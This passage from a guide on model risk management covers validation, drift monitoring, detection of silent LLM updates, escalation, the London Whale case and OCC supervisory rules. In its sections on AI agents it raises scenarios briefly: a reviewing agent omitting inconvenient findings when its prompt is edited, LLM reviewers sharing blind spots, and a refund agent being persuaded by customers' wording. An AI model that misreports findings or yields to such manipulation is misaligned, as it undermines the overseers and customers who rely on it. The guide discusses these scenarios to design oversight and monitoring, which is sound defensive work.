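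None of these studies randomly assigned banks to strong or weak validation or observed validators at work. German supervisors approved the models with the best data first, so the two groups of loans differed from the start. Behn and colleagues partly addressed this by looking only at loans under approved models, where they again found lower estimates at banks with more to gain. The results are good evidence that bias can survive validation and official approval, but they don't show how much worse the bias would have been without those checks. The US data have the same limitation, even though the 2011 guidance was in force for most of the period.

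### The supplier's figures and the hospital's

Suppliers also benefit when their models look accurate. For example, Epic, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, offered a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it, although little independent evidence about it was public. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of Epic's sepsis model on records of 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert level within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about one alert in eight was for a patient who developed sepsis.

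Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. One hospital's result could also reflect its patients or the researchers' definition of sepsis. Later findings partly support that objection. Lyons and colleagues (2023) tested the model at nine hospitals in one network and found that performance varied by hospital, with AUCs from 0.55 to 0.73, but all nine were below Epic's reported range. In 2022, the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the model and was recommending that hospitals train it on their own data.

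Another study, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024), suggests how the original results could have overstated the model's performance. When Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after clinicians began to respond to possible sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.62 to about 0.5, no better than guessing. The model may have been picking up signs that doctors already suspected the illness, a problem similar to the leaked account balances in the loan example.

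These studies tested the version of the model in use at the time, not the revised one. They don't show that Epic's staff were careless or dishonest, since a model can do well on its developers' data and badly elsewhere. They do show that buyers can test a model on their own records. A hospital can compare past scores with past diagnoses without the supplier's code or permission, and a bank can test a purchased credit score in the same way.

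### AI agents as validators

Independent reviews take a lot of skilled work, so banks have started to test whether AI can do some of it. Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025), researchers at the card company Discover, built two "crews" of LLM agents, described in *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*. Agents in the modelling crew explore the data, prepare the inputs, choose and train a model, evaluate it and write the documentation. In the review crew, separate agents check that the documentation complies with requirements, rebuild the model, assess its conceptual soundness, analyse its outcomes and write a report. Each crew has a judge agent, and a person can step in.

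Okpala and colleagues ran the crews of agents on datasets for card fraud, card approvals and the credit risk of a loan portfolio. They set the agents' temperature at 0.2, so two reviews of the same model could still differ. They say the results show that the crews are effective and robust. Tests on three datasets can show that agents are able to carry out the steps of a validation, but estimating how often they miss a serious fault would require many more models with planted or already confirmed faults.

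Agents have some advantages as reviewers, such as being able to compare every figure in a 200-page document with the code, or test hundreds of borrower segments overnight. Their pay doesn't depend on the outcome of a review, but the pay of whoever writes their instructions may. If the model's owner can edit the prompt, an agent told to "focus on material issues" may omit inconvenient findings. Agents also have only as much influence as the bank gives them, so someone with authority still has to act on their reports.

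An LLM used to review another LLM may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match only 33% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. Using another supplier's LLM as the reviewer may therefore help less than it seems.

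Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that LLMs acting as judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Both studies relied largely on test questions and on models that newer ones have since replaced, so their percentages don't apply directly to credit-model reviews.

Even a moderate overlap between the errors one LLM makes and the errors a second LLM misses can undo much of the benefit of a second check. Suppose an LLM makes a serious error in 100 of every 1,000 credit models it builds, and a reviewing LLM misses 10% of errors. If its misses are unrelated to the first LLM's mistakes, ten faulty models get through. Now suppose half of the errors come from a misunderstanding both LLMs share, such as how to average default rates. The reviewer misses all 50 of those and 10% of the other 50, so 55 faulty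 models get through. Adding another reviewing LLM with the same misunderstanding would only reduce the number to about 50.

Human validators can share developers' misunderstandings too, especially if they trained the developers or learned from the same textbook. The bank should therefore measure how often builders and reviewers miss the same faults, instead of assuming that either people or agents are independent. It could plant the ECB's averaging error and a dozen other known faults in copies of old model files, then record which ones the building LLM, the reviewing LLM and the human validators each miss. For faults that both LLMs miss, the bank needs a different kind of check, such as a fixed program that recalculates the default rate from the rules or a comparison with what borrowers repaid.

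## Monitoring a model in use

A validator's report describes how a model performed up to the day of the review. The bank may then use the model for years, while its customers, the economy and the software around the model change. The Federal Reserve and the other US agencies let each bank decide how often to check the model during that time, depending on the model's materiality and how quickly new data arrive.

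### What can change

Drift is a change after deployment in a model's inputs, in the relation between inputs and outcomes, or in the model's own behaviour.

Inputs change when different people apply. If the bank starts advertising to students, the loan-default model will receive more low incomes, though it may still predict each student's risk correctly. Inputs can also change even when the applicants are the same. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a score that counts recent credit enquiries. If a new lender checks everyone's record for a marketing campaign, everyone has one more enquiry and looks riskier, although nobody's risk has changed.

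The relation between inputs and outcomes changes when people with the same recorded finances become more or less likely to default. After a jump in rents, a borrower with an income of $50,000 and debts of $10,000 might have a 6% chance of defaulting instead of 4%, but their application would look the same.

The model itself can change too. A software update might make the loan-default model read annual income as monthly. An LLM's supplier can change the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), its standing instructions, its safety filters or the routing of requests to servers. Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that any of these changes can alter the model's behaviour while its name stays the same.

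Sudjianto and Zhang distinguish data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and suggest a way to tell which has occurred. Suppose the model predicts 200 defaults among 5,000 new loans, and 300 occur. For each new loan, validators find the most similar loan in the original test data. If the model predicted 200 defaults among the matched loans but about 300 occurred, it always underestimated defaults among such borrowers, and the bank now has more of them. If only about 200 of the matched loans defaulted, the relation has changed.

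The method can match only on what the bank records. If loan officers have become less strict about something that appears only in applicants' letters, the result will look like a change in the relation between the recorded data and loan outcomes. A single bad year in the economy will look the same, though its effect may pass without any change to the model.

### A monitoring plan

A monitoring plan states what the bank will measure, what it will compare the result with, how large a difference matters, how often to check, who is responsible and what that person does first. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners at NIST workshops in 2025 said baselines and thresholds for deployed AI were still lacking. The example bank therefore has to choose its own baselines and thresholds.

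| Metric | Baseline | Threshold | Frequency | Owner | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan-default model: share of applicants in each score band | Shares at validation | Any band moves by more than 2 percentage points | Monthly | Model owner | Find the inputs that moved |
| Loan-default model: loans 30 days late within three months | 2.5% | 3% | Monthly | Credit risk team | Compare with other lenders |
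| Loan-default model: defaults within twelve months | Predicted defaults | A limit that allows for correlated defaults | Quarterly | Validators | Match new loans with old ones |
| File summariser: serious errors in 200 sampled summaries | 10% | 14% | Monthly | Head of loan processing | Replay the faulty files |
| Refund agent: refunds to the wrong account | None | One | Continuous | Head of customer service | Stop automatic refunds |

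The bank should set the thresholds before launch. Otherwise, a manager who depends on the model and sees a result of 3.2% may find good reasons why the limit should have been 3.5%.

### The population stability index

The most widely used measure of input drift in credit risk is the population stability index (PSI), according to Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. The bank sorts applicants into bins, such as score bands, and compares each bin's share of applicants now with its share when developers built the model:

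PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ)

where *q*ᵢ is the original share of bin *i*, *p*ᵢ is its current share and ln is the natural logarithm. If no share has changed, the index is 0.

| Score band | Predicted default risk | Original share | Current share | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | 1% | 20% | 15% | 0.0144 |
| Second | 2% | 20% | 18% | 0.0021 |
| Third | 3% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
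| Fourth | 5% | 20% | 22% | 0.0019 |
| Riskiest | 9% | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |

The total is about 0.03. By custom, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action, a PSI between 0.1 and 0.25 calls for an investigation, and a higher PSI may mean rebuilding the model. Lewis, who named the index, proposed these limits in 1994. Potgieter and colleagues criticise the limits because they don't depend on the number of applicants or on a stated amount of change that the bank could tolerate.

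Under the customary rule, the bank would do nothing. But the average predicted risk has risen from 4% to 4.46%, or 460 more expected defaults per 100,000 loans to such applicants. The model may be predicting this increase correctly, but the bank still needs to know it is attracting riskier applicants.

The index also does not measure outcomes. The PSI would still be 0.03 if the actual default rate had doubled in every band, or if the safest band had become the riskiest. A low PSI is therefore evidence that the mix of applicants is similar, but not that the model's predictions are still right.

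Looking only at the average predicted risk would be worse. du Pisanie and colleagues show that shifts in two inputs can push the average in opposite directions and leave it almost unchanged. If incomes and debts both rise, for example, the bank's borrowers may be very different but have the same average score. The bank should therefore calculate the index for each important input as well as for the score.

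### Small samples and large ones

Even if the applicant population hasn't changed, two samples of applicants will differ by chance, and the PSI will be above zero. For samples of *n* and *m* applicants from the same population, PSI / (1/*n* + 1/*m*) approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With ten bins, this quantity exceeds 16.9 5% of the time. For two samples of 200 applicants, the 95th percentile of the PSI is therefore 16.9 × (1/200 + 1/200), or about 0.17. For two samples of 1,000, it is about 0.03.

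If a branch compared 200 applicants with 200 earlier ones, the population stability index (PSI) would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time even if the population had not changed. Potgieter and colleagues simulated an unchanged population with a fixed baseline, ten bins and only 50 current borrowers. The PSI still reached 0.25, the level that may call for a new model, in 24% of cases.

For a large portfolio, the usual limits are so far above the noise that a real change can stay below them, as in the five-band example. An ordinary significance test, by contrast, can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues compare two samples of 100,000 customers in which the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The test rejects the hypothesis of no change, with a *p*-value of 0.15%, but few banks would rebuild a model over half a percentage point.

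Potgieter and colleagues propose that the bank decide how much change it can tolerate in any one band, then test whether the data show a larger change. This makes the limit easier to connect to money. If no band in the table moves by more than 2 percentage points, the average predicted risk can't move by more than 0.02 times the sum of the five risks, which is 0.4 points. The riskiest band moved by 5 points, so the bank would have investigated.

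### Too many alarms

Suppose a bank checks 20 inputs every month, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Over a year, the bank should expect 12 false alarms from a model whose inputs haven't changed. An analyst who investigates the first eight and finds nothing may not look hard at the ninth, which could reflect a real change.

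The bank can tighten each check to 0.25%, which lowers the monthly chance of any false alarm to about 5%, but it will miss more of the smaller real changes. Or it can keep the 5% level and act only when the same input fails two months running. If the months are independent, this also gives each input a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, but it delays the bank's response by a month. The months won't be independent if the bank compares every month with the same small baseline sample, since any oddity in that sample will affect every comparison.

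Inputs such as income and debt tend to move together, so false alarms come in clusters. Five alarms in the same month may have one cause and shouldn't count as five pieces of evidence.

### Waiting a year for the answer

If the loan-default model starts to underestimate risk in January 2027, the bank won't have complete twelve-month outcomes for that month's loans until the end of January 2028. By then, the model will have made about 65,000 more automatic decisions. Banks have long had this problem. OCC (2006) workshop slides state that banks "cannot wait for backtesting results" and suggest watching the score distribution and comparing the model with others in the meantime.

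Early arrears are a more direct substitute because they come from borrowers' behaviour. Suppose 2.5% of past borrowers were 30 days late within three months. The bank would then expect 125 such cases among 5,000 new loans. If it sees 170, the excess is about four standard deviations, assuming borrowers fall behind independently. The bank gets this warning nine months early.

But the relation between early arrears and default can change. If the bank moves the first payment date to the week before payday, more people will pay late without being any more likely to default. If it starts rescheduling loans after one missed payment, fewer late borrowers will go on to default. When the twelve-month outcomes arrive, validators should check whether the early warnings were right, and adjust the threshold if they weren't.

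### How a model's decisions change its own data

A bank judges its model on outcomes that the model has influenced. Suppose the model estimates that 200 existing borrowers each have a 30% risk of default, and the bank offers them all lower instalments. The bank expected 60 defaults but sees 30. In a back-test, the model would appear to have overstated the risk by a factor of two, but its estimate may have been right and the lower instalments may have prevented the other 30 defaults.

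If developers then retrain the model on these results, it will rate such borrowers as fairly safe. The bank will stop offering them help, and their defaults will rise again. To avoid this, the bank has to record what it did for each borrower and compare borrowers who received the same treatment. Withholding the offer from a small random group is more reliable, but hard to justify if the bank already has good evidence that the offer helps.

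Once a model is in use, the lender still can't see whether refused applicants would have repaid, so the random approvals that help validators before launch remain just as useful. Without them, a model that wrongly rates self-employed people as high-risk could pass every routine check.

Frequent corrections also make drift harder to see. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how monitoring for drift works when the bank or developer keeps intervening in response to it, and Rao and colleagues record no answer. At a minimum, the bank should run an untouched copy of the validated model alongside the current one. If the current model matches outcomes only because it was adjusted six times in a year, the copy's results will show how far the original has drifted.

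### Finding out that an LLM has changed

A bank that buys an LLM may not be told about every change to it. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine suppliers' public documents and interfaces. All nine gave their models versioned names, but only five documented a name that customers could use to stay on one fixed version, and only two published a central list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek, for example, kept the name "deepseek-chat" while replacing the model behind it several times.

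No supplier gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in its published safety tests. Six suppliers' terms also restrict benchmarking or competitive use in ways that might discourage outside testing, so the bank should make sure its contract allows monitoring. The study covers only public information, and suppliers may tell large customers more.

Ordinary software monitoring won't detect this kind of change because it counts failed requests, and the LLM still returns fluent text. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of outputs and their similarity to earlier ones. If the average summary shrinks from 300 words to 220, something has probably changed, though the shorter summaries may be better.

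A more sensitive method is to send the same prompt on a schedule and compare the probabilities the LLM gives to possible next words. Some suppliers report the logarithms of the highest probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompt consisting of the single letter "x". The logarithms vary a little between identical requests, so the test averages them over several requests and measures the gap between the old and new averages. It then repeatedly shuffles the old and new responses together and splits them into two groups. If the shuffled groups rarely differ by as much as the real ones, the model has probably changed.

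In tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models, this method could often detect a single step of extra training. It separated changed from unchanged models about as well as rerunning 100 algebra questions (AUC 0.92 versus 0.88). At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the algebra questions.

Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 commercial LLM services every hour for more than four months, and found 37 likely changes at 29 of them. Nobody confirmed the changes with the suppliers, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new server software. It works only on services that report probabilities, and only 23% of the services the team could reach through one large gateway did so.

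*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) avoids that requirement by searching for prompts where two candidates for the next word are almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model alters how often each one appears. The method needs only the output text, costs a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method, and worked on 131 services. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, so there is no need to search for new prompts after each change.

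These methods can show that a model has changed, but not whether it still summarises payslips correctly. To check that, the bank has to rerun its own fixed cases. It could run a lightweight change detector every hour and 200 loan files every week, and rerun the files immediately whenever the detector finds a change. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes blocking any update that fails such tests. A bank can do this only with version pinning.

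### Degradation that the supplier's tests missed

Two published cases show how hard monitoring is even for a company that can inspect its own systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025, including the one in the software that picks Claude's words. Another fault, which began on 5 August, sent about 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September.

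The company's benchmarks, spot checks and trial releases to small groups had not caught the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

A bank's weekly test would probably have missed it too. If 0.8% of requests were sent to the wrong server at random, a test of 200 files would include one or two of them on average, with a 20% chance of including none. Once a request had gone to a wrong server, its follow-ups tended to go there too, so some customers had many bad responses while others had none. At 16%, about 32 of the 200 files would have been affected, but only if the bank ran its test in that hour.

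The second case involved changes to a product but not to its underlying model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced complaints about the company's coding agent to three changes in March and April 2026. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept discarding the agent's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and added an instruction to keep replies short. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. The instruction had passed weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, one showed a 3% drop.

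A drop in an agent's success rate from 80% to 77% is easy to miss. A bank would need about 2,900 test cases before the change and another 2,900 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. Using the same cases both times reduces the number needed, because their difficulty doesn't change between runs.

Anthropic says the second case did not affect its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude. A bank that had built its own agent on the API would have avoided all three changes, but one that had bought the finished product could have had a worse agent even with the model's version pinned.

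### Sampled reviews and corrections

Fixed test cases can miss a lot, so staff also have to check some of the system's real work. If officers fully check 200 summaries a month and find serious errors in 20, the error rate is 10%, give or take about 4 percentage points. One month's sample is too small to distinguish 10% from 13%, but a year's is large enough.

Officers will find more errors if they concentrate on difficult files, but the bank must then adjust the error rate to reflect all files. Suppose 300 of a month's 3,300 files have poor scans. Officers check 100 of these and find 40 errors, then check 100 of the other 3,000 and find six. The raw error rate is 23%. Weighting each group by its size gives (300 × 0.40 + 3,000 × 0.06) / 3,300, or about 9%.

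Reviewers should judge the finished summary even if the bank also monitors each component. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) describes a hypothetical trading system in which a supplier's upgrade changes the results without triggering an alert, because no single part is broken. The summariser's three components had success rates of 97%, 95% and 98%. If each rate falls by one percentage point, no component may trigger an alert, but the share of faulty summaries rises from 9.7% to 12.5%.

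The bank can collect officers' corrections during normal work at no extra expense, but they are hard to interpret. Suppose officers corrected 8% of summaries at launch and correct 4% six months later. Either the summaries have improved or the officers are checking less carefully. The bank can find out by putting a wrong figure into each of 50 summaries and removing it before anyone makes a decision. If officers caught 80% of these errors at launch and now catch 60%, the estimated error rate has fallen by a third, from 10% to 6.7%, even though corrections fell by half. This estimate assumes that real errors are as easy to notice as planted ones.

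Customers' complaints about the refund agent are more one-sided, since few people report an overpayment. Surveys have a similar weakness. A participant in the NIST workshops warned that people tend to ignore pop-up questions unless they are unhappy.

### Tool errors and rare disasters

The refund agent's tool calls provide data on every request. If 1% of its calls to the payment system normally fail and the rate jumps to 4% overnight, somebody has probably changed the software on one side. But a refund to the wrong account still counts as a successful call, so the bank should also watch what the agent does. With 2,500 requests a month, a rise in the share of refunds from 60% to 66% is too large to be chance. It might mean that customers have found wording that persuades the agent, or that the bank has charged thousands of people a fee by mistake.

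Such totals are of little use for rare, severe events. Suppose one request in 10,000 leads the agent to send money to a stranger. The bank would see no such case in 78% of months. If the rate tripled, it would still see none in 47% of months, so a month without a case is weak evidence that the agent is safe. Waiting for a statistically convincing number of cases would mean accepting the harm, so the plan sets the threshold at one case.

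Near misses are more frequent than actual harms and can give an earlier warning. If the payment system usually blocks 40 forbidden refunds a month and then blocks 80, the agent is attempting refunds it did not attempt before, even though no customer has lost money. Near misses help only with harms that some control can block. If the agent tells one customer about another's account, no payment fails and no limit applies, so reviewers have to look for such disclosures in the conversations.

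## Findings, escalation and repair

A monitoring alert is useful only if someone acts on it. Suppose the loan-default model predicted 200 defaults among 5,000 loans made in one month, and a year later the bank counts 410. Validators have to investigate because this exceeds the limit of about 390, which already allows for a bad economy.

Other lenders had a normal number of defaults that year. Validators split the loans by source and find that 2,000 of the borrowers came through a price-comparison website. The model predicted 80 defaults among them, but 290 occurred. Among the other 3,000 borrowers, it predicted 120 defaults and 120 occurred. The validators then check payslips and find that the website sends household income, which the model treats as the applicant's own.

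### One finding from discovery to closure

The validators now record a finding. OCC examiners limit each of their findings to a single concern and write it under five headings, set out in the OCC's *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026). A bank can use the same headings for its own findings.

| Heading | Entry for the loan-default model |
|---|---|
| Concern | The model predicted 80 defaults among 2,000 website borrowers, and 290 occurred |
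| Cause | The model treats household income as the applicant's income |
| Consequence | About $1.26 million of unexpected losses on each month's loans |
| Corrective action | Obtain the applicant's own income and retest the model |
| Commitment | The head of consumer lending will finish within 60 days |

The validators also rate the finding's severity, using limits the bank set in advance. The bank counts any fault that could cost more than $5 million a year as high severity. This one could cost $15 million, and it leaves about 210 extra borrowers a month with debts they can't pay.

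Finding the cause prevents a bad repair. If developers multiplied every prediction by 2.05 to match the total, the model would predict 164 defaults among website borrowers, still far too few. It would also predict 246 among the others, for whom its original prediction was exactly right.

Use of the model also needs to be limited during the 60-day repair period. From the day of the finding, loan officers decide all website applications and check income against payslips. At 3,500 applications a month and 15 minutes each, this takes 875 hours a month, which gives the owner equally good reasons to finish the repair and to ask for the limit to end early.

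Once the website sends the right figure, validators rescore the 2,000 old loans. The model now predicts 275 defaults against the 290 that occurred, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They repeat the test on the next month's loans, which weren't used to find the fault. A validator, rather than the owner, then closes the finding, because the owner wants the officers back and so isn't impartial. Nobody will know for another year how loans approved with the corrected data turn out, so the validator also sets a date to check them.

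### Choosing a response and who may authorise it

The bank had other options. It might allocate authority like this:

| Response | When it suits | Who may authorise it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalibration: rescale the predictions | The model ranks borrowers well but gets the level wrong | Head of model risk, after a retest |
| Overlay: adjust the outputs by hand | The cause is known but the repair will take weeks | Head of model risk, with an expiry date |
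| Narrower use: exclude some cases | The fault affects a group the bank can identify | Model owner or any validator |
| Fallback: use a simpler model or staff | Nobody knows which cases are wrong | Model owner or any validator |
| Rollback: restore the previous version | A recent change caused the fault | Model owner, if the old version's validation is still current |
| Withdrawal: retire the model | No repair within the existing design would work | Model risk committee |

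One person can restrict the model, but lifting a restriction requires a validator's retest and, for a high-severity finding, the committee's agreement. Lifting requires more checks because removing a restriction too early can do much more damage than imposing a needless one, which wastes some staff time.

An overlay is quick but crude. Multiplying website applicants' predicted risks by 3.6 would correct the total, but it would also raise predictions that were already right. The model had scored applicants who live alone correctly, because they have no other household income. The overlay would raise such an applicant's risk from a correct 3% to almost 11%, and the bank would probably refuse the loan. The bank should keep the unadjusted predictions for later back-tests.

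High-severity findings and disputes between validators and the model's owner should reach the model risk committee within days. The board needs to hear when the likely loss exceeds what it agreed to tolerate, when a high-severity finding passes its deadline, or when one cause affects several important models. If six other models use the website's income figures, the head of consumer lending can't settle the problem alone.

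### Suspending the refund agent

Validators investigated the loan-default model before restricting it, but the refund agent needs to be restricted before the investigation starts. One refund to the wrong account crosses the agent's threshold, and it could send out up to $10,000 a day, the payment system's cap, while people discuss the cause.

The employee on duty should therefore be able to suspend the agent without asking anyone. Suspending it means revoking its permission to make payments, since an instruction in the prompt to stop paying is not enough. The employee also has to cancel any payments the agent has already queued and preserve the logs before anyone changes the system.

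Suspending the agent causes little disruption if employees can take over its work. The agent handles about 82 requests a day, and at ten minutes each, two employees can process them. If the bank has since reassigned everyone who knew how to process refunds, managers will be reluctant to suspend the agent for one mistake.

Suppose the traces show that two customers had the same name and the agent picked the first search result. Staff search the old traces for the same mistake, repay the affected customers and try to recover the money. Developers then change the payment system so that it returns a refund only to the account that paid the fee. This is better than telling the agent to be careful with names, because it works even when the agent picks the wrong customer. If a supplier's update had caused the mistake, the bank might roll back to the old version while it tested the new one.

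Validators retest the agent on several hundred requests involving duplicate names, then run it in shadow mode. The model risk committee decides whether to restore its payment permission, perhaps with a $50 limit for the first month.

### The London Whale

JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office invested the bank's spare deposits. In 2012 one of its traders in London, nicknamed the London Whale for the size of his trades, held a huge position in credit derivatives, whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. The bank lost about $6 billion. The bank's task force reported on the losses in January 2013, and a US Senate subcommittee published a 300-page report that March.

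The office measured its risk partly by value-at-risk (VaR), an estimate of the one-day loss it should exceed on only one day in 20. In January 2012 the office's VaR put the whole bank over its $125 million limit for four days running. According to the Senate report, senior executives, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary increase to $140 million after hearing that a new model would soon lower the figure.

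The bank's model reviewers approved the new model at the end of the month. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of the breach. The reviewers had required only limited back-testing. They knew that staff copied data between spreadsheets by hand, and they described the process as "error prone". Their approval included a plan to automate the calculation, but the office never automated it.

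The office's reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million. The office had expected some fall, because it thought the old model overstated its risk. But the bank later found a mistake in a spreadsheet formula that had lowered the figure, as Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) reported. To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet divided the change by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average, which halved every result. For a rise from 2% to 3%, it gave 1 / 5, or 20%, instead of 1 / 2.5, or 40%.

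Meanwhile, according to the Senate report, the position tripled in three months, from $51 billion to $157 billion in face value. The office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. Another measure projected a yearly loss of $6.3 billion, but a risk manager dismissed the figure as garbage. In May the bank abandoned the new model and restated the office's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

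JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) called the office's judgement, execution and escalation in that quarter "poor". In January, though, the bank detected the VaR breach and the news reached the chief executive, so "escalation" is too broad a word for what went wrong. The failure was in the interim limit. Executives raised it when they could have made the office reduce its position, and the reviewers let the office use a model with a known weakness at once, with no penalty if the repair never came. The breach would have stayed visible if they had kept the old VaR in force until the office had automated the new calculation and run both models side by side.

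A correct VaR might not have prevented the loss, because managers also disregarded other measures that didn't have the error. The task force also found that some risk managers didn't feel independent enough to challenge the office.

The bank was also judging itself, so the Senate's account is a useful check. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan's London Whale review*, suggested that the task force had gone easy on Dimon, whose role it assessed in terms "consistent with the conclusions he himself has reached".

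### Matters Requiring Attention

The mildest step that bank examiners at the OCC and FDIC can take is a supervisory observation, which a bank may ignore. A Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) is a written concern that the board must ensure is corrected. If the bank doesn't correct it, the agency may take enforcement action, such as a cease-and-desist order. The FDIC used to call its version a Matter Requiring Board Attention, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

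In August 2026, the two agencies issued a final rule that redefined unsafe or unsound practices and made MRAs harder to issue. As they explain in the Federal Register (2026), the tests for imprudent practices and for unsafe or unsound practices now both depend on material harm to the bank's finances or risk to the deposit insurance fund. The test for an imprudent practice is easier to meet, though, because future harm need only be reasonably expected under foreseeable conditions, not likely. Examiners can also issue an MRA for a violation of banking law, but they intend to do so only for substantive violations, such as those that are systemic or have more than a minimal effect on customers.

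The loan-default finding would probably not qualify as a matter requiring attention (MRA), because a loss of $15 million a year is 0.05% of a $30 billion bank's assets. Examiners could offer an observation, but they could not ask for a plan or track what the bank did. They also could not turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank kept ignoring it. One commenter wanted them to have that power, but the agencies replied that such decisions belong to the bank unless its condition or circumstances change.

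Inaccurate refusal letters to thousands of applicants might justify a matter requiring attention (MRA) even if they cost the bank nothing, because the agencies treat the Equal Credit Opportunity Act as a banking law. But the agencies won't issue MRAs under federal consumer financial law to banks with more than $10 billion in assets. The CFPB supervises those banks under that law, and it has cut back its own enforcement.

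Some opponents said the new standard would stop examiners from acting early. The agencies answered that it would have allowed examiners to issue an MRA about Silicon Valley Bank's exposure to rising interest rates in 2022, before the bank failed. That answer is fair for a large financial exposure but less convincing for a model fault whose size nobody knows yet. In January 2012, an examiner at JPMorgan Chase might have seen only an error-prone spreadsheet and a falling VaR, and would have had trouble showing that material harm was foreseeable. The rule lowers the threshold for larger and riskier banks, which might have helped the examiner.

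Once an MRA exists, the bank must name the people responsible, and examiners normally check progress every quarter. The bank must submit any request for more time in writing before the deadline, and the examiner must record why the delay is acceptable. If the bank finishes the work but it proves ineffective, the MRA counts as past due. If the same problem returns within three years of closure and again meets the standard for an MRA, the new MRA counts as a repeat.

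Examiners must close a matter requiring attention (MRA) as soon as they have validated the repair, without waiting to see whether it lasts. The agencies say that keeping repaired problems open inflated the number of MRAs and distracted boards. The rule makes sense when the repair is to add a missing control, because an examiner can test the new control immediately. A repaired credit model may need a year of outcomes to show whether the repair worked, so a bank that applies the rule to its own findings should still check the model later.

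The number of MRAs has also become a poor guide to how well banks manage their models. Bloomberg Law's *OCC Joins Fed Push to Trim Supervisory Red Flags Issued to Banks* (2026) reported that the OCC was already reviewing its outstanding MRAs in February 2026. The total could therefore fall without banks fixing any problems. In a news release on the August changes, the OCC (2026) gave financial risks priority over concerns about policies, process and documentation, which account for many model findings.

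### How escalation decays

Escalation at banks usually lapses because they grant one reasonable exception after another, and rarely because they decide to stop. Suppose the owner of the loan-default finding gets three extensions of 60 days. By the end of the third, the finding is 240 days old and has never been recorded as overdue. The bank can guard against this by counting days overdue from the original deadline and requiring a more senior person to approve each extension.

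Overlays can become permanent because they remove the pressure to repair the model. A year later, the website may attract different borrowers, and nobody may remember where the 3.6 came from. An overlay should expire automatically, and loan officers should then make the decisions until somebody renews it or repairs the model, so that the bank doesn't go back to the faulty predictions.

Model owners may also bargain over severity, especially if they have 180 days to fix a medium finding but only 60 to fix a high one. Sometimes new evidence shows that they are right and the loss is smaller than validators thought. The bank should record both the original and final ratings, with the evidence for any change. If validators downgrade a third of their high findings after meeting the owners, and the files contain no new evidence, the ratings were probably negotiated.

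An alert that nobody owns is the easiest failure to prevent. The bank could have spotted the problem in website borrowers' early arrears nine months before it showed up in defaults. If the arrears alert had gone to an employee who had left, the bank would have made another 18,000 website loans in those nine months, with about 1,900 unexpected defaults and $11 million of losses. Every alert needs a named owner and a deputy, and should go to their manager if neither responds in time.

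A bank's records can reveal most of these problems. Suppose it has 40 open findings and reports two as overdue. If 14 have passed their original deadlines, the bank is fixing findings much more slowly than its report suggests. Repeat findings are a better measure of the quality of repairs. If 12 of the 50 findings closed in the past three years have come back, owners are fixing symptoms rather than causes, or validators are closing findings too easily. The bank should also list overlays more than a year old and alerts for which nobody recorded a decision.

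People can improve these figures without improving any models. If managers lose bonuses over overdue findings, they will press validators for longer deadlines or fewer findings. A drill is harder to game. The bank can send an unannounced false alert about a misdirected refund on a weekend and time how long staff take to suspend the agent. If they take three days, a real fault could have cost the bank up to $30,000.

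## Records that let someone else check the claim

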